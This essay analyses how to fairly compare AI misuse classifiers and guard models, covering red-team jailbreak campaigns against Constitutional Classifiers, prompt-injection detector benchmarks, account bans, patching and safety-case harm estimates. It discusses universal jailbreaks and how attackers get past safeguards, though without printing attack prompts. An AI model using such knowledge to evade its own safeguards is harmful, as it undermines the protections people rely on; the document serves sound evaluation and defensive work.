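To compare two misuse classifiers fairly, a tester sets both to the same false-positive rate (FPR), has the same attackers target each with the same budget, and counts the harmful requests each one catches. Few published tests of AI safeguards do all of this. Anthropic's researchers have paid people to attack several generations of classifiers, but those classifiers had different refusal rates. Developers of guard models mostly run a fixed set of prompts and rank the models by one summary score. Readers can still make some comparisons from these results if they check which system and threshold produced each number.

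### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic trained on synthetic requests and answers. A language model wrote this data from a list of rules called a constitution. The abstract reports results from two different systems. Attackers spent more than 3,000 hours on one without finding a universal jailbreak. The other increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation.

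Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attackers worked an estimated 4,720 hours, based on usage logs, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so "over 3,000" is a cautious figure. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate the researchers call impractical.

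They then built improved versions with smaller classifiers and new thresholds.

| System | Refusals on real traffic | How the researchers attacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, four kinds of weapon | about 44% | People, for over 3,000 hours |
| Improved version, four kinds of weapon | about 1.74% | Prompts from the attacks on the prototype |
| Improved version, chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | Automated jailbreak attempts |

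The last system blocked over 95% of the automated attempts, compared with 14% for the model on its own. That is a good result against attacks that do not adapt to the classifier. The large effort by human attackers was directed at a system that nobody would deploy, so the paper does not measure how well the deployable systems hold up against people who adapt to them.

The 0.38-point increase is also a rough estimate, because it amounts to only 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Allowing only for chance in which conversations were sampled, the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

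### Four systems under human attack

In Constitutional Classifiers++, Cunningham and colleagues had people attack systems with refusal rates low enough for a product. They compared four:

1. The last-generation system has one classifier for requests and another for answers.
2. The exchange classifier reads each answer together with the request that led to it.
3. The two-stage cascade has a small model check everything and pass about 10% of traffic to a larger one, which decides.
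4. The production system replaces the small model with a probe that reads the guarded model's internal activations. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and a weighted average of the two scores then decides.

A cascade saves computation because its first stage doesn't refuse any requests. A false positive there only triggers a second check, so the first stage can use a low threshold and have a high false-positive rate while the whole system's rate stays low.

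The attackers tried to get a model to answer eight questions. The researchers counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attack methods that got more than five questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Traffic refused | Extra computation, last generation = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
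| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The column on added computation is the most reliable. The production system adds about a thirtieth as much computation as the previous generation did, and Anthropic puts its total overhead at roughly 1%.

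The last-generation system has both the highest refusal rate and the highest vulnerability rate. Raising its threshold to match the others' refusal rates would make it miss more attacks, so the unequal refusal rates can't explain its higher vulnerability rate. The cascade and the production system are harder to compare. The production system has the lower vulnerability rate but refuses about 39% more traffic, and some of its advantage could come from a lower threshold.

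The vulnerability counts are also very small. If the last-generation and production systems were equally easy to break, the production system would still have had at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two about 15% of the time, because it received far fewer queries. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. A gap that large between them and the last-generation system would arise by chance a little under 5% of the time. The counts therefore support the claim that the newer designs are better than the old one, but not a ranking among the newer three.

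The four systems also guarded three different Claude models. For the last two campaigns, Anthropic replaced half the questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave the attackers sample questions with marking schemes. Better-prepared attackers should find more weaknesses, so these changes probably made the newer systems look slightly worse than they are.

A vulnerability rate divides the number of successful methods by all the queries attackers sent while looking for them, so it can't be converted into an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get through. It also depends on who is attacking. In the paid programme, no single method got the cascade to answer all eight questions in the detail an unguarded model would give. Expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks of the cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools.

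### Refusal rates and false-positive rates

The traffic figures in the table include correct refusals. With a base rate of π,

refusal rate = π · detection rate + (1 − π) · FPR

Suppose 0.02% of traffic is harmful and two classifiers each refuse 0.05% of all traffic. The first detects 90% of the harmful requests and the second detects 40%. Correct refusals make up 0.018% of traffic for the first and 0.008% for the second, which leaves false-positive rates of about 0.032% and 0.042%. Matching the two by refusal rate therefore holds the better classifier to a stricter false-positive rate and understates its advantage. The difference in false-positive rate is negligible when misuse is very rare, but it can be large for more common harms.

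Anthropic's summary describes the production system's 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries and calls it an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%. The description is roughly accurate, but the 87% compares two different measures. The 0.38% is the increase in the share of conversations refused, beyond the model's own refusals, while the 0.05% is the share of single queries that the classifiers flag. Compared with the 0.073% that the last-generation system refused in the same study, the drop is about a third.

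One experiment by Cunningham and colleagues holds the FPR fixed. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat and replayed about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work they had not used for training. The best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. It beat the smaller of two separate classifiers, nearly matched the larger one, and did better still when combined with it. This experiment provides the like-for-like comparison that the human campaigns lack, but because the attacks were replayed, the attackers could not adapt to the classifier being tested.

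The probe and the separate classifiers had the same false-positive rate on one set of harmless requests. On another set, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, so the two were not matched for users such as chemists.

### Guard models ranked by F1

Papers on guard models usually rank them by the F1 of their default verdicts, which combines precision and detection rate. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, present ARBITER, an 8-billion-parameter guard model that generates an argument for a harmless reading of a prompt, then one for a harmful reading, and then selects between them. They trained three versions on different collections of prompts. The table shows each version's results on one test set, AEGIS2.0, and the F1 it would have if only 1% of the prompts were harmful.

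| ARBITER version, by training data | Detection rate | FPR | F1 on the test set | F1 at 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 86.0% | 13.5% | 87.1 | 11.3 |
| WildGuardMix | 92.2% | 38.5% | 81.9 | 4.6 |
| ToxicChat | 73.9% | 12.6% | 80.1 | 10.4 |

The WildGuardMix version has a higher published F1 than the ToxicChat version, but it also flags three times as many harmless prompts. At a more realistic share of harmful prompts, its F1 falls to less than half that of the ToxicChat version. An F1 ranking therefore depends partly on the mix of prompts used in the test.

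The mix of harmful and harmless prompts in a test can hide a very large difference in FPR. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, ARBITER and its rival AprielGuard had similar F1 scores, 97.6 and 96, but their FPRs were 7.6% and 31%. ARBITER's figures imply that this test has nine or ten harmful prompts for every harmless one, so even a classifier that wrongly flags almost a third of the harmless prompts produces few false positives compared with its correct flags. In real traffic, harmless prompts vastly outnumber harmful ones.

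Kang and colleagues tested 19 guard models on Poly-Guard, which they designed to have a balance of harmful and harmless examples. When half the examples are harmful, a program that flags everything has a precision of 50% and a detection rate of 100%, for an F1 of 66.7. On rules based on the EU's AI Act, only Granite Guardian's 3-billion-parameter version scored higher, with 67.9. The smallest LlamaGuard 3 scored between 46 and 52 in every domain, about the same as deciding what to flag by tossing a coin.

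The study used default verdicts because commercial services such as Azure Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrail often don't give customers a score. It also reports detection rates and false-positive rates, which are more useful than the F1 because they don't depend on the mix of harmful and benign prompts.

### Rankings that change with the rate

Prompt injection detectors provide the clearest published reversals. Jacob and colleagues tested existing detectors on their PromptShield benchmark and trained new ones from several base models.

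| Detector | AUC | Detection at 1% FPR | At 0.5% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| PromptShield on FLAN-T5-base | 0.971 | 70.7% | 62.9% | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| PromptShield on FLAN-T5-large | 0.985 | 55.6% | 46.3% | 40.6% | 35.7% |

PromptGuard, from Meta, has a much higher AUC than InjecGuard and catches more attacks at an FPR of 0.1%, but InjecGuard catches more at 1% and 0.05%. In the second pair, the smaller model's detection rate is 15 points higher than the larger model's at an FPR of 1% but 15 points lower at 0.05%. The smaller model is therefore the better choice for a buyer who can accept an FPR of 1%, and the larger is better for one who needs 0.05%.

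The results in the right-hand column, at an FPR of 0.05%, may be unreliable. The whole test had about 24,000 examples, so that rate means at most 12 false positives. A detector trained on 5,000 examples beat the same detector trained on 20,000 at that rate, by 50.7% to 47.5%, but was worse at every other rate. Jacob and colleagues also chose their thresholds using the evaluation data, and write that in retrospect they should have used the validation set. The reversals at 1% are based on far more false positives and are harder to dismiss.

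Testing at default settings would not have revealed these results. At the default threshold of 0.5, PromptGuard caught 22.8% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 2.9%. To reach a false-positive rate of about 1%, the researchers had to raise the threshold to 0.99988.

### The same rate on different data

Meta reported that PromptGuard caught 71% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. On the PromptShield benchmark, it caught less than 13% at the same nominal rate. The two tests used different attacks and set the threshold on different harmless prompts, so the two detection rates are not directly comparable.

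The successor, Llama Prompt Guard 2, comes in two sizes. Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* reports an AUC of 0.995 for English jailbreaks and a detection rate of 88.7% at an FPR of 1% for the smaller one. Meta measured that detection rate on a private benchmark, which Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* describes as separate from the training data. The best PromptShield detector had a detection rate of 94.8% at the same FPR, but on PromptShield's own benchmark. The first PromptGuard's results changed with the test set, so the six-point gap between these two detection rates doesn't show which detector is better.

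Other tests of Prompt Guard 2 give very different results. At the default threshold, Mozilla.ai's *Prompt Guard* reports an F1 of 0.24 on one set of injections, a detection rate of 97% on another, and an FPR of 3.2% on harmless prompts. Islam and colleagues report an F1 of 0.077 for the smaller version on AEGIS2.0. That score is probably low largely because AEGIS2.0 tests for content the model wasn't designed to detect. According to Meta's *Prompt Guard*, the model detects jailbreaks and prompt injections. A plainly worded request for something harmful is neither, so the model is correct to pass it, but AEGIS2.0 counts that as a miss.

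Newer papers report different metrics. *PIShield* (2025) gives average false-positive and false-negative rates, with each detector at its own threshold. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also reports detection rates at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Those false-positive rates are high by the standards of malware detection, but fixing them lets readers compare detectors at the same rate.

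*Gate AI* (2026) shows how to compare a detector with a rival whose results are available at only one operating point. For each dataset on which the rival has a published false-positive rate (FPR), the developers adjust their own threshold until their FPR matches, then compare the scores. This works because only one of the two detectors needs an adjustable threshold. However, the comparison holds only at the rival's chosen FPR, and the developers acknowledge that choosing the threshold on the test data slightly favors their own product. Where the rival has no published FPR, they set their own to 1%, so the two rates may not match.

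### Two classifiers, two rates and two kinds of request

Even when two classifiers are tested at the same FPR and on the same data, which one is better may depend on how many harmful requests come from people trying to evade detection. Suppose tests of two invented classifiers gave these detection rates, where "under attack" means against attackers with one fixed budget.

| | A, no attack | A, under attack | B, no attack | B, under attack |
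|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR of 0.05% | 95% | 40% | 88% | 70% |
| FPR of 1% | 99% | 80% | 92% | 75% |

If a share *q* of harmful requests are attacks, the overall detection rate is

(1 − *q*) · detection without attack + *q* · detection under attack

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| FPR of 0.05%, a tenth are attacks | 89.5% | 86.2% |
| FPR of 0.05%, half are attacks | 67.5% | 79.0% |
| FPR of 1%, a tenth are attacks | 97.1% | 90.3% |
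| FPR of 1%, half are attacks | 89.5% | 83.5% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, A and B catch equally many harmful requests when about 19% of those requests are attacks, and B is better only when the share of attacks is higher than that. At 1%, A catches more of both the attacks and the other harmful requests, so it is better at any share. Someone who tested only at 1% would pick A and might then deploy it at 0.05%, where it misses 60% of the attacks.

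The developer can't solve the problem by accepting a 1% false-positive rate, because with 10 million requests a day, that would mean about 100,000 false alarms instead of 5,000.

Counting all missed requests equally may also be wrong, because people who work to get past a safeguard are likely to be more dangerous than people who give up at the first refusal. If a missed attack does more than about 2.1 times the harm of a missed plain request, B is the better choice at a 0.05% false-positive rate even when only a tenth of harmful requests are attacks. The share of attacks, *q*, will also probably be higher after deployment than before it, because once a classifier blocks nearly all plain requests, people who still want an answer have to attack it.

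### How an antivirus laboratory handles false alarms

Antivirus buyers face the same difficulty, since each product's maker chooses its threshold. AV-Comparatives, an independent testing laboratory, doesn't try to equalise these thresholds. For its *Malware Protection Test* (2026), it ran 20 consumer products at their default settings on 10,000 recent malicious files in March 2026. Each product first scanned the file. If the product raised no alarm, the testers ran the file and checked whether the product prevented or reversed the damage.

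The laboratory then ran harmless files through the same procedure and counted the false alarms. It groups products with similar protection rates into clusters and lowers the award of any product with more than ten false alarms.

| Product | Malicious files missed, of 10,000 | False alarms | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-Secure | 2 | 19 | Advanced |
| Kaspersky | 3 | 2 | Advanced+ |
| Fortect | 5 | 10 | Advanced+ |
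| Microsoft | 7 | 3 | Advanced+ |
| Malwarebytes | 41 | 23 | Tested |
| Panda | 83 | 54 | Tested |
| Trend Micro | 91 | 8 | Tested |

F-Secure and TotalAV tied for the fewest missed files, but F-Secure got a lower award than ten other products. The testers cluster F-Secure and Microsoft as equal on protection and use false alarms to separate them. This is reasonable because a difference between 2 and 7 misses in 10,000 is weak evidence of how well each product will detect next month's malware. Guard-model papers seldom treat such small differences as ties. Islam and colleagues rank ARBITER first on WildGuardMix with an F1 of 89.10 against 89.02 for the runner-up, although ARBITER's score varied by 0.20 between training runs.

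F-Secure and Fortect both use Avira's engine, and their scans detected the same share of malware. Yet Fortect had about half as many false alarms and three more misses. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) explains that products that share an engine can differ in their settings, lists of approved files and additional detection methods. A test of the engine alone would not have shown the difference that determined the award.

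A weakness of the bands is that a single false alarm can change a product's award. Fortect had exactly ten false alarms and would have lost the top award with eleven. The false-alarm counts also aren't FPRs, because several false alarms from one application count as one. The protection rates don't describe everyday malware either, because the laboratory starts with slightly more than 10,000 files and removes some that every product caught, to bring out the differences between products.

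Antivirus vendors dispute false alarms by arguing, for instance, that the wrongly flagged software is too new, that hardly anyone uses it or that no customer has complained. AV-Comparatives rejects most of these arguments because a rule that wrongly flags a rare file can just as easily flag a common one. AI developers could make the same excuses when their classifiers block an unusual but legitimate biology question, but the flaw that caused the mistake could just as easily block a common question.

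The laboratory requires business products to have a protection rate of at least 90% and no false alarms on common business software, with a looser false-alarm limit for other files, according to a fact sheet reposted on a security forum (harlan4096, 2026, in *AV-Comparatives*). A test of AI safeguards could likewise set one false-positive limit for ordinary conversations and another for the work of, say, hospital pharmacists.

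The March test has no attacker who responds to the products. It runs every product on the same malicious files, and the people who wrote those files may have been trying to evade any of the products or none of them.

### What a shared test of AI safeguards would need

The first requirement is a common policy on what counts as harmful. Prompt Guard 2's scores show the effect of testing a classifier against a definition of harm that differs from its own. A tester could limit the harmful set to requests that every participating developer forbids, and the harmless set to requests that all of them allow. The tester should report results separately for requests on which the developers disagree.

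The tester must also run all the classifiers on the same harmless requests, which the classifiers' developers shouldn't have used for training. They would use one part of these requests to set thresholds and another to measure the realised false-positive rate, and would keep specialist requests in a separate group. Traffic from a single provider isn't ideal, because a classifier tuned on it would have an advantage.

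Developers would then have to let the tester set the threshold, or submit their systems at several agreed FPRs. A company that refuses could still take part at its own operating point, with the tester adjusting the other systems to match, as the *Gate AI* developers did with their own product. The tester should not be a competitor. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, compare five companies' guardrails by weighted F1, and one of the five is the product of their employer, Enkrypt AI. The results could still be right, but the company chose both the data and the score.

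Equalising the attack budget takes the most resources. FAR.AI's leaderboard tests every model with the same jailbreaks, but it doesn't include adaptive attackers or harmless requests. In a shared test, attackers of similar skill would need equal time and the same feedback on each system. The tester should also vary the order in which they attack the systems, because they'll apply what they learn from one to the next. A probe that reads one model's activations can't be moved to another model, so some safeguards could only be tested with the model they guard. Those tests would compare complete products, including each model's own refusals.

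Counting rare vulnerabilities would take far too long. The last-generation rate in Anthropic's study was 0.019 per 1,000 queries. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from a rate half as high, a tester would need roughly 2.6 million queries per system, or about 23,000 hours of work at the pace of the attackers in Anthropic's last campaign. Recording how many questions each method answers, and how completely, would take less work because a method that answers three questions out of eight would then provide information too. Automated attackers could run many of the queries, and people could work on whatever the automated attacks fail to break.

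## Deciding how much authority the test result should have

Suppose a neutral tester ran such a shared test, with the same false-positive rate, traffic and attackers for every classifier. Developers and regulators would still have to decide how much authority to give the result. They could use it alone to decide which of two classifiers is better or whether a model is safe to release, or they could weigh it with other factors.

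### The argument for letting the test decide

No single author makes the whole argument for letting the malware practice govern misuse classifiers. Reconstructed here from claims that different researchers have made, it runs as follows:

1. Harmless use vastly outnumbers misuse, so a classifier is only usable at a very low FPR.
2. Attackers adapt to a classifier, but their time, money and skill are limited.
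3. Small curated test sets predict performance in deployment poorly.
4. So developers should rank classifiers by their budget curves at a low FPR on production-scale data, and choose by that ranking.

Axelsson argued for the first premise in intrusion detection, and Nguyen and colleagues for malware. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the second, an attacker with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Pendlebury and colleagues supplied evidence for the third using Android apps. For AI, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that guard models did substantially worse on new prompts than on prompts from public benchmarks. None of these works contains the conclusion in the fourth line.

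The first premise is too strong, because the cost rule can justify a high FPR when a miss would be catastrophic. Even if all three premises were true, they would only show how to measure detection. The conclusion also requires that the classifier with the better curve allows less harm, and nobody has defended that premise.

That premise is already in trouble when two curves cross. If *g*(*b*) describes how attackers' budgets are distributed, the share of harmful requests that a classifier misses is

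∫ (1 − *D*(*α*, *b*)) · *g*(*b*) d*b*

If classifier A detects more than B at every budget, A misses less whatever *g* is. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on *g*, and we can't learn how patient or rich future attackers will be by testing a classifier. The most serious objection is that the integral counts every miss equally.

### When one success is enough

Suppose two classifiers both stop 99% of attacked requests. Against A, each request has an independent 1% chance of getting through. Against B, one attacker in a hundred knows a method that always works, and the others always fail. If a thousand attackers each need 20 answers to complete a project and get one try per answer, practically none will complete it against A, but ten will against B.

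Persistent attackers can still beat A, but they need about 100 tries per answer. That is 2,000 requests in all, of which 1,980 fail, so the provider has many chances to notice them. The ten attackers who beat B send 20 requests each and never trigger a flag.

A defender of the malware practice can reply that the tester should count attackers instead of requests, so that the curve plots the share of attackers who still have no universal jailbreak after a given effort. This is a better measure, but it needs many red-teamers. If none of 20 succeeds, up to about 14% of equally skilled attackers might still do so. Showing that fewer than one in a thousand would succeed takes about 3,000 red-teamers.

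Jailbreaks also differ in how much harm they allow. Anthropic and its partners have drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. Graders score four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If the gain over existing tools is zero, the overall level is zero. One of the company's examples is a jailbreak that gets a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell. This jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

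The bypass that led to export controls on Fable 5 shows how far apart these judgements can be. It might have counted as a few misses in a test of requests, but the US government considered it serious enough to restrict the model. When Anthropic tried to reproduce the one working exploit in the report, however, every model it tested succeeded, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Although Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the bypass minor, others can check its comparison with weaker models. A developer needs a severity score as well as a detection rate to tell harmless misses from disastrous ones, but the score can't replace the rate because it doesn't measure how often attackers succeed.

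### One layer of several

Malware products also have layers. *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector in which about 2,700 handwritten rules check each file first, and a machine-learning model classifies only the files the rules don't match. On one test set, the rules alone caught 23% of the malware and flagged 0.96% of the harmless files. On a newer one, they caught 34% and flagged 0.89%.

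Those rules have no adjustable threshold, so this system can't give a customer an FPR of 0.1%, however well the model performs at that rate on its own. The researchers traced the false positives partly to legitimate Python installers and to programs in a grey area between harmless and malicious, so better rules might solve the problem.

The rules also changed the results under attack. Ponte and colleagues had an attacker alter malicious files by four increasing amounts. The combined system's detection rate fell or stayed roughly level for the two smaller amounts, then rose for the two larger ones because those alterations happened to trigger a rule. The rise isn't a real gain in security, since an attacker with the larger budget could have stopped at the smaller alterations. But it does show that the model's own detection curve is a poor guide to the combined system's.

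In an AI product, the model may refuse a request that the classifier misses. On OpenAI's tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. Suppose a developer adds the same classifier to both, and it misses 10% of those requests. If its misses were unrelated to the model's refusals, 4.1% of requests would get through with Sol and 0.85% with Astra. The misses and refusals are probably related, as the misses of two malware detectors can be, so the true shares could be quite different.

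This can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. One might miss 10% of attacks, including every attack that Astra answers, while another misses 20%, all of which Astra refuses. The second scores worse when tested alone but protects the product better. Testers can avoid this problem by attacking the whole product with each classifier installed in turn, at least for the layers that act immediately. Access controls and later monitoring are harder to include, and *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research institute GovAI, notes that today's evaluations largely leave them out. It also recommends a separate assessment for each major way a model is sold, since companies offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers.

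### Bans, monitoring and patches

A malware attacker with a copy of the detector can practise in private, and no one interrupts. Someone attacking a commercial AI service has to use an account, which the provider can close. Suppose every failed try sets off a flag and the provider bans an account after *m* flags. If a try takes time *t* and succeeds with probability *p*, and a new account takes time *h* to obtain, the average time to the first success is about

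*t* / *p* + ((1 − *p*) / *p*) · (*h* / *m*)

The numbers here are invented, with one minute per try and a ban after five flags.

| Success per try | Time to get a new account | Average time to first success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none needed, no bans | 1.7 hours |
| 1% | 3 hours | 61 hours |
| 0.5% | 3 hours | 123 hours |
| 1% | 12 hours | 239 hours |

Halving the attacker's success rate doubles their work, but stricter identity checks quadruple it here, so a test of the classifier alone would not measure most of the protection. Bans give the developer another reason to want few false positives. At an FPR of 0.1%, a harmless user who sends 20 messages a day would collect a fifth flag after about 250 days, so a lifetime limit of five flags would eventually ban harmless long-term customers.

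The attacker may face a stricter system as the attack goes on, because the threshold can change. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

Clymer and colleagues suggest testing bans separately. In their main test, red-teamers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds the corresponding time to their score. A different team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust for illegal methods that the team can't use. This keeps the main test running smoothly and still gives red-teamers a reason to avoid flags.

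Patching can also make a test result out of date. Once a model is public, far more people search for jailbreaks than any red team could employ, and one of them may publish a method that everybody else can use without effort. The developer can retrain the classifier within days. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer updates the safeguards every 24 hours, pays for reported jailbreaks and buys others on black markets. The researchers also simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the limit because attackers needed time to carry out their projects, so a developer who promised to respond within a month would be fast enough.

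That reasoning fails for harms that take a few days, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge. It also assumes that the developer learns of the jailbreak, but the developer has nothing to respond to if the method sets off no flags and the attacker tells nobody. A budget curve with the defences frozen is therefore most useful for quiet attacks, and it understates the budget that noisy ones need.

### Preparing for a known test

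If people use a published test to decide which classifier is best, developers will train for it. FAR.AI's leaderboard comes with a Minimal Standard, under which safeguards should withstand combinations of well-known jailbreak techniques. Timm and colleagues point out that developers can easily patch weaknesses found this way. Patching them makes the model safer against those techniques, but its next score is then weaker evidence of how it would cope with others. Improvements can be narrow even when developers have no known test to prepare for. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal biology jailbreaks among the expert's variants fell from 10 to zero, while the numbers in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose.

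FAR.AI gives a pass and a fail different weight. A model that fails lacks protection that other companies already have, but one that passes may still be insecure, since the standard leaves out adaptive attacks, among other things. This seems right for any fixed test, and it's a reason not to treat a small lead in a ranking as proof of anything.

Testers can make it harder for developers to prepare for the test by keeping their requests secret and replacing them often. Clymer and colleagues would forbid the developer to train on the red team's attempts, except through the same patching process that handles real jailbreaks. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra to check that they still fail, and adds new rounds of automated attacks. Rerunning the old jailbreaks alone would mostly measure how well the company had fixed known problems.

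Companies can also abuse vague standards. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that companies grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and gain from grading them low. The companies' bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks also forbid participants to publish their findings without permission. So when a company reports that nobody has found a serious jailbreak, outsiders can't easily tell whether the safeguards were strong or the grading was lenient. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to grade submissions and publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which would presumably benefit from more outside testing, but the companies do have the conflict of interest he and Barton-Cooper describe. A test with a fixed FPR and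 a fixed attacker budget leaves a company less room to choose a flattering interpretation.

### Traffic that outsiders can't see

Only the provider has the production traffic needed to measure the FPR, so outsiders can't repeat that half of the test. They can still attack the product if they have access to it, since that doesn't require seeing anyone's conversations. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for instance, tested Fable 5's safeguards both before and after the June update, and Anthropic has promised government partners early access to the safeguards on future models.

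An auditor could check the FPR without publishing any conversations. The auditor would pick the days at random after the developer had frozen the threshold, watch the provider run the count, and read a sample of the flagged conversations under a confidentiality agreement. This would be far better than relying on the provider's own figure. The audited rates still wouldn't allow a fair ranking of companies, because each company's rate would come from its own users. A coding service and a chatbot for students could have different FPRs with the same classifier.

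The production-scale rule is therefore much easier to follow when one company compares two classifiers for its own product. Comparisons between companies have to use shared collections of harmless requests, which have all the problems of public data.

### From hours of attack to expected harm

The main alternative to a ranking is a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, takes its definition from a British military standard: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides the work on misuse safeguards into five steps:

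1. State what the safeguards must achieve, and against whom.
2. Describe the planned safeguards, including those that control access and those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, partly from third parties.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and justify the decision.

A budget curve belongs in the third step. The institute also lists tests on existing datasets and automated attacks as possible evidence, but treats none of them as decisive.

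Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at the institute, show how a developer might use red-teaming to estimate harm. Experts first write a representative set of requests an attacker would need for a particular project. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). The developer then plots a curve for each red-teamer, showing the number of requests fulfilled against hours spent, adds the time lost to bans, and extends the curves beyond the end of the test.

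The rest of the calculation estimates how much that delay reduces harm. Let *a* be the number of attempts a year, *H* the average harm from a successful one, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to invest. If *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, the expected harm per year is

*R* = *a* · *H* · ∫ *p*(*t*) · *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates *R* once with the guarded model available and once with no model at all. The difference, called the uplift, is the harm that the model adds. To find *p*(*t*) for the guarded model, the developer starts with the unguarded one. Suppose an attacker makes *Q* requests per unit of time, and evading the safeguards for *r* requests takes an extra *E*(*r*). Then

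*p*\_guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*\_unguarded(*r*/*Q*)

The attacker makes the same progress as before, only later. Safeguards reduce harm because some people give up first.

In this invented example, there are ten attempts a year. With the first safeguard, attackers spend a week on evasion for every week of useful work. With the second, they need six weeks to find a universal jailbreak, after which that safeguard stops nothing.

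| Time an attacker will invest | Share of attackers | Success, no AI | Success, unguarded | Success, steady cost | Success, six weeks once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 weeks | 30% | 1% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| 16 weeks | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% | 5.5% |
| Successes per year | | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.085 |
| Uplift | | | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.025 |

If each success does $1 billion of damage, the unguarded model adds $220 million of expected harm a year, the model with the first safeguard $10 million, and the model with the second $25 million. But a red team that stopped after five weeks would get nothing past the second safeguard, while some attacks would have got past the first from the start. The budget curves up to that point would therefore favour the second safeguard, even though it allows more expected harm.

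The table departs from the published formula in one place. For the second safeguard, the formula gives an attacker with eight weeks no chance of success, because the jailbreak takes six weeks and the remaining two aren't enough to do the work. Without AI, the same attacker would have a 1% chance. That attacker would presumably stop using the model, so the table uses 1%. Otherwise, a strong safeguard could seem to make the world safer than if the model didn't exist.

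### Where the budget curve enters

The curve enters through *E*(*r*). If *n* requests make up the project and the tester measures the budget in total hours of attack, the number fulfilled by hour *b* is

*r*(*b*) = *n* · (1 − *D*(*α*, *b*))

and *E*(*r*) is the same curve with its axes exchanged. For this to work, the test has to meet several conditions. Hours have to be the unit, since altered features or floating-point operations can't be added to the length of a project. The budget has to cover all the requests together, because an attacker who spends ten hours on a method can reuse it on the next request. Red-teamers also have to attack the whole system, and partly useful answers should count in part.

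The FPR, *α*, plays a smaller role here than in malware testing. It affects the estimate only through the threshold, and the model leaves out the harm that false alarms do to users. A service that blocked every request would have an uplift of zero. The risk argument therefore can't replace the rule about low FPRs, and the developer still has to weigh the reduction in risk against the harm to legitimate users.

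The estimate is also very uncertain. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say that cautious choices throughout could make the evaluations "cry wolf". A tenfold disagreement among experts about the number of attempts produces a tenfold disagreement about the harm. Researchers could measure some of the inputs better. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues for testing directly how much a model improves people's ability to do harm. That requires testing the model both with and without safeguards, which *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that companies rarely do.

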